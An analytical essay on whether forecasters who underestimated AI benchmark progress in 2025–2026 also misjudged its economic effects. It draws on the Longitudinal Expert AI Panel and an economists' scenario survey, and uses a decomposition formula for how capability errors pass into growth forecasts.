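The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task that an AI system completes in about half of its attempts, where length is the number of hours the task takes a human expert.

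| Quantity | January 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $105 billion in August, without xAI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 in mid-2026 |
| METR time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | about 12 hours in February |

Revenue was again well ahead of the forecast. Steady growth from $30.5 billion to $110 billion would have produced roughly $70 billion by August, but You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion. Cotra had called $110 billion a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting value. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. Cotra's 80th percentile was $300 billion, so the outcome may still fall well inside the range.

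Extrapolating each company's trend would have produced a closer forecast, but still one that was too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that the two would be equal in August 2026 at about $43 billion each. The combined $86 billion is about a fifth less than the actual total. Part of the gap may be an accounting difference, because Anthropic counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share.

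The Epoch Capabilities Index was much closer to Cotra's forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a current value of 161 and growth of 15 points a year, which is near the straight line from 154 to 169. Traders were more optimistic in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a play-money market that matches the survey's question. Their odds imply a median of about 174.

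The time horizon, however, grew much faster than Cotra had expected. In February, METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too low, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR might not be able to measure a horizon that long, because few of its tasks were long enough.

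AI Digest asked survey respondents how quickly the time horizon would double. The answer is ln 2 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record time horizons over the preceding twelve months. Odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* imply a median of about 3.9 months, while a rise from 4.8 to 24 hours in a year is one doubling every 5.2 months. Cotra's forecast was therefore nearly right on one summary of capability and far too low on another, so a correction based on benchmark errors would depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

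In August, Cotra also reviewed ten predictions about particular tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that AI systems were reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was the furthest ahead, and several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Logistics was only roughly on schedule. Cotra knew of no clear case of an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought planning a wedding was well out of reach.

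## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: one panel asked about capability and economy for three years

The AI Digest survey had only one revenue question, which is too few to show whether the same people err in the same direction on benchmarks and on the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute is asking the same people many questions of both kinds in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is due to run into 2028.

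Murphy and colleagues recruited the panel's 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research. The panel also includes a sample of the US public and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters. The institute plans a monthly survey, called a wave, and finished the tenth in July 2026. Not everyone answers every wave. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) draws on 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

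The panel suits a ranking test better than the earlier datasets do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who disagreed about the distant future gave similar short-range forecasts, which left few differences to compare. On this panel, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions, so the disagreement is mostly between individuals within professions.

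Panelists often give 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, which allows a rough estimate of outcome percentiles. They also answer in different months, so a gloomy mood on one day is less likely to lower a person's forecasts on both kinds of question.

### Capability: forecasts for 2030 that 2026 overtook

The panel's main capability questions are about programming and mathematics. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The METR question uses a time horizon that requires success in 80% of attempts, rather than the 50% in AI Digest's question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one when the panel began.

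| Question | Date | Median expert | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | End of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | End of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem | 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 |

In the programming forecast, made between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute commented that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and noted that the question could no longer resolve below 33%. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in a review of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone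 underestimated it*, that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

A reader's comment on the institute's post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. When the survey opened, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Even so, the forecast of 14% amounted to only about two problems solved by the end of 2026.

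The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. As with the 2030 forecasts of training costs, we can identify only the forecasts that were too low when judging them this early. The final count of overpredictions may be larger than it looks now, but not by much, since a score cannot exceed 100%.

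The time-horizon question is officially open until the end of December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track for about 6 hours by the end of the year. If so, all three groups' forecasts will have been much too low.

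The experts also seem to have expected progress to slow. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, though they had been the more cautious group on AI in the 2022 tournament.

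#### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Todd reports that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems, was also proved with AI that November, after Todd had published the review.

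Several panelists gave low forecasts because they thought that current systems could apply known techniques but could not invent the new concepts such problems demand. Some expected that only an entirely new kind of system could do so. Those panelists were wrong about capability. Others gave low forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and they concluded that the early dates were almost impossible however good AI became.

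The second reason is a forecast of an institution's timetable, and it could still prove right. If the question requires the prize to be awarded, even the Navier–Stokes solution, the earlier of the two, cannot count before September 2028. The question would then resolve as "no" for 2027, and a forecaster who gave a 1% chance would score very well despite greatly underestimating AI. An analyst studying errors about capability should score the date of the solution and exclude forecasts that relied on the two-year rule.

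All four capability forecasts were therefore too low or look likely to be. But these are not four independent results, because better reasoning by language models raises scores in both mathematics and programming. The panel's record on capability also provides little evidence about skills such as running a project or handling physical objects.

### The economic forecasts

Most of the panel's economic questions are still unresolved, as the table of the experts' median forecasts for 2030 suggests. The junior hire figure is the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have up to one year of experience.

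| Question | Starting value | Median expert, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% as shown, later revised to 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity used for AI | 1.0% | 7% |
| Junior hires | 7% | About 7% |
| Valuation per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million |
| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide | 36 GW | 92 GW |

Work hours are the exception, because the outcome for an earlier date is already known. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%. The forecasters seem to have underpredicted, as they did on the benchmarks.

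The only resolved adoption forecast was too low, but it probably overestimated growth. Panelists saw a starting value of 2%, which was later revised to 4.1%, so a panelist who answered 4% expected AI use to double. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as the revised figure, use actually grew by about 39%. Had the institute shown panelists 4.1%, those who expected a doubling would have answered 8.2% and those who expected an extra two percentage points would have answered 6.1%, both of which would have been too high.

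The 2030 forecast doesn't look clearly too low either. From 5.7%, the share would reach about 14% at the end of 2030 if it kept rising by 1.6 points a year, or about 30% if it kept growing by 39% a year. The experts' forecast of 18% is between the two, and the public's 10% is below both. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

Among economic measures, forecasters most clearly underpredicted revenue. Todd writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The AI Digest respondents also underestimated revenue for 2025. Forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared.

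That success deserves only modest credit, since it is easy to be right when forecasting no large effect within a year or two. But it shows that people can greatly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about GDP over the same period.

#### The questions still open

The experts' median forecasts for AI's share of US electricity consumption were 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Superforecasters said 3%, 6% and 10%. The 2027 forecast implies roughly a fourfold rise from the starting value, so the panelists evidently expected AI to keep advancing. In their written explanations in the second wave, they disagreed mainly about construction and efficiency. Some expected a shortage of power lines, permits and chips to hold consumption down. Others thought more efficient chips would lead companies to run more AI, saving little or no electricity. A panelist could predict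 every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about electricity by misjudging construction or efficiency.

Junior hiring is hard to classify. Experts expected the junior share of hiring to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10% by then. It had been 15% in 2019 and 2023. As with labour force participation, a lower share means more impact only if AI is the cause. Some panelists blamed weak hiring on the general state of the economy, so a fall to 4% would not by itself show that forecasters had underestimated AI.

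The valuation question depends on the stock market. Experts expected the top AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee in 2030, about 40% more than in the third quarter of 2025, and $32 million in 2040. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and the same chance of $21 million or more. Some panelists attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies increase revenue without hiring. The two groups might give the same number for opposite reasons. If a bubble burst, we couldn't judge from the resulting error how well either group understood AI.

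The data-centre forecast of 92 gigawatts was within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. Superforecasters said 86 and the public 83. Panelists who copied the agency's figure would share its error, which would look like a bias common to the whole panel.

Forecasts of economy-wide growth reach much further ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the wave of June and July 2026, the median expert expected growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10%. For developing economies, the forecast was close to 6% even with rapid progress, about the same as their average in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring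 manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Test scores have no bearing on whether this view about trade and development is correct.

### One panelist's errors on both kinds of question

Todd's review gives a first look at how one panelist's errors compare across questions. For the end of 2026, Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. Both forecasts were higher than most panelists' but still far too low. Todd's time-horizon forecast of 6 hours seems close. On work, the outcome for 2025 fell within Todd's range, and Todd's forecast of 12% for 2027 may still prove right.

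Todd thinks only one forecast may have been too optimistic, that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. Revenue would have to more than double after July to reach that level. But it had more than tripled in the first half of the year, so it isn't certain that the forecast was too high.

If the revenue forecast proves too high, Todd will have underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted revenue, and raising the revenue forecast because of the benchmark errors would have made it worse. For 2025, Ajeya Cotra overpredicted benchmarks and underpredicted revenue. Two people who chose to publish their own scores can't establish a correlation, but neither case suggests that a forecaster tends to err in the same direction on both subjects.

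### The rise in expected impact

In spring 2026, the institute again asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040, a question it had first asked in the panel's first wave in summer 2025. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

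| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

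The averages changed little, but some individual forecasts moved more, in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. In the nine months between the two waves, AI reached a programming score that experts had expected in 2030, five years early, but most panelists evidently did not conclude that AI would matter far more than they had thought.

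The revision cannot show whether forecasts about capability and the economy moved together, because the question combines them. One panelist might have raised their forecast after seeing better test scores, another after seeing AI companies' revenue, and a third because of fears about war or political control. To find out, the institute would need to repeat a pair of questions, such as those on FrontierMath and work hours, and check whether the people who raised one forecast also raised the other.

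### A question about votes that looked like a probability

The first wave also included a question on the overall speed of AI progress, and the published result was misleading. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

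The survey had not asked for those chances. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, following up a point that another reader had raised, explained why the two can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it does not. The average share the expert should expect is

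0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 15% = 29%

The expert's probability is 20%, but the best answer to the survey question is 29%. The panel's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, which makes the average the best answer. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 15%, the share in the more likely case.

We also can't recover the panelists' own probabilities of rapid progress from the published 23%. Someone who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. Many panelists probably did not reason this way, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The answers therefore mix predicted votes and personal probabilities in unknown proportions.

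The institute corrected the paper and its announcement in late 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended using a future vote, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that the institute needs some way to score the forecasts. They also replied that the error had no large effect on the results, because the paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but considered the question important because only a handful of the paper's 18 questions were about AI progress in general. titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability first and for the panel's likely verdict separately.

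In spring 2026, the panel answered a clearer question about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The median probability was 80%, and the median year, if it happens, was 2050. This is a real probability, but it is still about other people's judgement. Both questions are poor measures of capability for a study of carry-over, because an error could come from misjudging AI or from misjudging one's colleagues.

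### The first test across individuals

The institute could already use the forecasts to check whether the panelists with the lowest FrontierMath forecasts also gave the lowest figures for work hours and electricity. It can't compare the direction of their errors until the outcomes are known.

The first sizeable batch of questions resolves at the end of 2026. The capability questions include LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. The economic questions cover junior hiring, valuation per employee, data-centre capacity, and the average payment US chatbot users would need to give up AI for a month, which is a measure of how much they value it. Experts and superforecasters both put this average at about $450. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists noted that a few heavy users with very high answers dominate the average, so the outcome could depend on who happens to be in the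 sample.

None of these four economic questions measures output. The 2027 questions make a better comparison because they include electricity use and, as Todd's forecast shows, work hours. By then the institute should be able to compare each person's errors on programming and mathematics with their errors on how widely people use AI. The work-hours result will need two versions, one that accepts the 2% starting value and one that measures growth from 4.1%, because the choice of starting value could reverse the sign of the error.

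## How an error about capability passes into an economic forecast

Most of the expert panel's economic questions are still open, but the way people build an economic forecast already limits how much an error about AI's capabilities can affect it. Suppose a forecaster considers several levels of AI progress, gives each a probability, and decides what would happen to the economy at each level. Their overall expectation is

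E[Y] = Σ p(s) × E[Y | s]

Here Y is an economic outcome such as GDP growth, s is a level of AI progress, and p(s) is the probability of that level. E[Y | s] is a conditional forecast, the outcome the forecaster expects if AI reaches that level. We multiply p(s) by E[Y | s] for each level, and the Σ means that we add up the results.

A forecaster who underpredicts capability gives too little probability to the higher levels. Their benchmark errors are a reason to correct p(s). But test scores don't show what firms and workers would do with better AI, so the same errors are not by themselves a reason to change E[Y | s]. If a prime marks the corrected values, the full correction is

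E′[Y] − E[Y] = Σ (p′(s) − p(s)) × E[Y | s] + Σ p′(s) × (E′[Y | s] − E[Y | s])

The sum before the plus sign is the pass-through, the change from correcting the probabilities alone. The sum after the plus sign is the change from correcting the conditional forecasts, and it can be positive or negative.

A forecaster might give fast progress a 20% chance and expect growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, which makes their overall forecast 2.4%. If the right probability was 60%, correcting it would raise the forecast by 0.8 points, to 3.2%. But if growth would be 2.5% with fast progress and 1.5% without it, the right forecast was 2.1%. The forecaster underpredicted AI progress and overpredicted growth, so correcting only the first error would make the growth forecast worse.

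The correction also gives more weight to the conditional forecast for fast progress. If that forecast is wrong by 5 points, the overall forecast is wrong by 1 point when fast progress has a 20% chance, and by 3 points when it has a 60% chance. So the more a forecaster has underpredicted capability, the more the corrected forecast depends on this conditional forecast, which can't be checked against benchmark results.

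### Forecasts at three levels of AI progress

Karger and colleagues asked for every part of this formula in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Most of their results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and less cited than those invited, though weighting the answers by experience and region changed little.

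Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

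A capability counts only if AI can provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. But the instructions warned that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. As in the expert panel's scenario question, respondents had to predict which description other people would judge the best fit.

The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median economic forecasts. "Overall" forecasts take all scenarios into account. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049, and participation is the labour force participation rate at the start of 2050.

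| Group | Probability of rapid progress | Growth, overall | Growth if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

AI experts thought rapid progress only slightly more likely than economists did, but expected much more growth from it.

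The economists' forecasts still imply a large change over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy in 2050 would be 25% bigger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Labour force participation was 62% in early 2026, and economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even with slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The further drop to 55% in the rapid scenario equals about 10 million workers.

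### How far a correction moves the growth forecast

The economists' median forecasts for each scenario make it possible to calculate the pass-through.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

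For the late 2040s, the formula gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.59%.

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the growth forecast by 0.20 × (3.5 − 2.0) = 0.30 percentage points. The next table shows the same calculation for larger corrections.

| Correction | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
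| None | 2.47% | 2.59% | 57.6% |
| 20 points from slow to rapid | 2.73% | 2.89% | 56.7% |
| All of slow to rapid | 2.97% | 3.17% | 55.9% |
| Rapid progress certain | 3.30% | 3.50% | 55.0% |

Even if these economists were certain of rapid progress, the growth they expect would rise by less than one percentage point. No correction to their capability forecasts could produce a forecast of explosive growth, because none of their conditional medians is close to it.

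The calculated 2.59% differs from the economists' overall median of 2.5%, and for participation the gap is 0.7 points. The formula holds exactly for one person's averages, but not for group medians. For example, three people might each think slow and rapid progress equally likely. One expects growth of 1% if progress is slow and 9% if it is rapid, another expects 2% and 3%, and the third expects 3% in both cases. Their overall expectations are 5%, 2.5% and 3%, so the group's median is 3%. But their median forecasts are 2% for slow progress and 3% for rapid progress, which average 2.5%.

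Medians also leave out part of the upside. For the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, the economists' median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. A common rule of thumb estimates the mean by weighting these 30%, 40% and 30%, which gives 3.8%. The true pass-through is therefore probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

#### From a benchmark error to a probability

Anyone correcting the probabilities must also decide how far to move them. Suppose benchmark scores as high as those of 2026 were twice as likely in a world heading for the rapid scenario as in one heading for the slow or moderate scenario. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would then raise the economists' 14% to about 25%. If the scores were five times as likely, it would raise it to about 45%. If the extra probability came from the slow and moderate scenarios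 in proportion to their original probabilities, expected growth in the late 2040s would rise by about 0.11 percentage points in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

High mathematics scores might justify only the smaller update, since the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any factory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They tested open-ended work by having AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. If this gap persists, a forecaster could underpredict every benchmark and still be roughly right about the probability of rapid progress.

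#### Evidence from differences between respondents

The economists' answers also suggest that pass-through is small in practice. Karger and colleagues compared economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability with those who gave it a below-median one. The above-median group forecast slightly higher growth and slightly lower participation, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

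The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its economists expected faster AI progress than those in the main survey. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and their median probability of slow progress was 25%, compared with 40%. By the formula, this shift should add about 0.15 percentage points to forecast growth in 2025–2029. The median growth forecast was 2.5% in both surveys, but many people round their answers, which could easily hide a difference that small.

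For the late 2040s, the panel's economists did expect more growth than the other sample, at 3.0% instead of 2.5%. Their conditional forecasts were also higher, including 2.5% instead of 2.0% for slow AI progress and 4.0% instead of 3.5% for rapid progress. Much of the gap therefore comes from different views about the economy at a given level of AI, rather than different views about AI. Because the two samples contain different people, the comparison cannot show how a person who changed their mind about capability would revise their growth forecast.

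### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about the economics. If that were true, better capability forecasts would settle most of the dispute. Karger and colleagues tested the claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

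The paper first fits a probability distribution to each respondent's percentiles. The survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the paper derives a single distribution for slow and moderate progress combined. It then pools the respondents and divides the total variance into four parts. The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2.0% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

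| Source of variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth 2025–2029 | Economists, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

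Unlike the invented pair, who disagree mostly about capability, the real economists disagree almost entirely about effects. In their growth forecasts, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about whether progress will be rapid accounts for 0.3%. These shares correspond to standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth. Both are small compared with the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts.

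These percentages describe what the economists believe, and the beliefs may be wrong. To isolate disagreement about the scenario, imagine that everyone accepts the same expected growth for each scenario but keeps their own probabilities. The variance of their overall forecasts is then

(growth if rapid − growth otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities of rapid progress.

The difference in growth is about 5.4 points for the invented pair but about one point for the economists, so even large differences in the economists' probabilities hardly change their growth forecasts. If they expected a difference of about seven points, with growth above 9% in the rapid scenario, their disagreement about capability would matter as much as their existing disagreement about effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth from rapid progress,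 even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes capability look less important than it is. The economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17% to 60%, and they expected growth to be 0.6 percentage points lower in it than in the moderate one. The method counts the resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation, using a standard deviation of 30 points for the probability of slow progress, raises capability's share of the disagreement over near-term growth from about 2% to about 10%, though effects still account for most of the disagreement.

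Karger and colleagues add that two people can imagine different AI systems from the same description, which would make a disagreement about capability look like one about economics. They think this happened only to a limited extent. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### Whether the conditional forecasts are too low

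The economists' conditional forecast for rapid progress is low for a world in which machines can do most work as cheaply as people. They expected growth of 3.5% 15 to 20 years after such machines arrive, but US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. In some growth models, growth keeps accelerating if AI can automate both production and research, because more output pays for more machines and ideas, which raise output again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, provided that AI exists that can broadly replace human labour.

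The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario matters more than any correction to the probabilities. If growth in that scenario were 30% a year, a rate discussed in the explosive-growth literature, instead of 3.5%, expected growth would rise by 0.14 × 26.5 ≈ 3.7 percentage points, even with only a 14% chance of rapid progress. Making rapid progress certain but keeping the 3.5% forecast would add 0.9 points.

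The conditional forecasts could be low for the same reason as the benchmark forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. People who stay close to the last known value would underpredict both a fast-rising test score and growth in an economy unlike any in the past. The benchmark errors would then be evidence about E[Y | s], because the same habit would lower both parts of the formula.

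The forecasts of AI use at work offer some support. The median economist expected generative AI to assist 8.0% of US work hours at the beginning of 2030 if AI progress is slow, 12.9% if it is moderate and 24.2% if it is rapid. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 belongs to the same series, a steady rise of 1.6 percentage points a year would bring the share to about 12% by the beginning of 2030, which is close to the moderate forecast and about 50% above the slow one.

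The groups' answers fit less well with the idea that one habit of caution lowers both kinds of forecast. Superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability of any group, but they expected more growth than economists did if it happened. Superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher median probability than those in the main survey (15% compared with 10%), but expected lower growth under it in the late 2040s (3.4% compared with 4.0%). Ranking individuals on both forecasts would be better evidence, because it would show whether those who gave rapid progress a low probability also expected low growth if it happened.

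#### Reasons to expect modest growth from capable AI

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some economists argued that people would remain the bottleneck in many sectors, so automating everything around them would achieve little. Others said it takes years to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, or expected trade wars, ageing and lower immigration to offset the gains. In the rapid scenario, a large exit from the workforce or serious social unrest could reduce GDP.

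Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They think institutions can shorten such delays, for instance by reforming drug testing. If they are right, growth depends partly on policy, and the same AI capabilities could produce quite different growth rates in two countries.

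The underlying dispute is whether very capable AI would itself remove these delays. A system that can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, as in the rapid scenario, might also be able to reorganise one quickly, but it could not shorten a legally required trial or make an ageing population younger. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed within human control. People who expect AI to automate nearly all work, including building and adopting more AI, reject that comparison, and the disagreement cannot be settled with benchmark scores.

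Estimates for much weaker AI also vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who started from the tasks that GPT-4 could perform with suitable software, estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates concern AI roughly as it was in 2024, so most of the sevenfold to nineteenfold gap comes from assumptions about adoption and which tasks are worth automating.

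The conditional forecasts could also be too high. Even with slow progress, the median economist expected 2.0% growth in the late 2040s, but the two official long-run projections in the paper are 1.3% and 1.6%. If the official projections are more accurate, the economists could be overestimating growth in every scenario while underestimating the chance of rapid progress. Lowering all three conditional forecasts by half a percentage point would reduce the overall forecast by more than moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise it.

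Conditional forecasts are slow to test because only one scenario will occur. If AI in 2030 matches the moderate description, nobody will be able to score the forecasts for rapid progress.

### High spending with little measured productivity

AI investment shows how a forecaster could be badly wrong about AI and nearly right about GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how building data centres had affected output. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, and analysts kept raising their forecasts of it.

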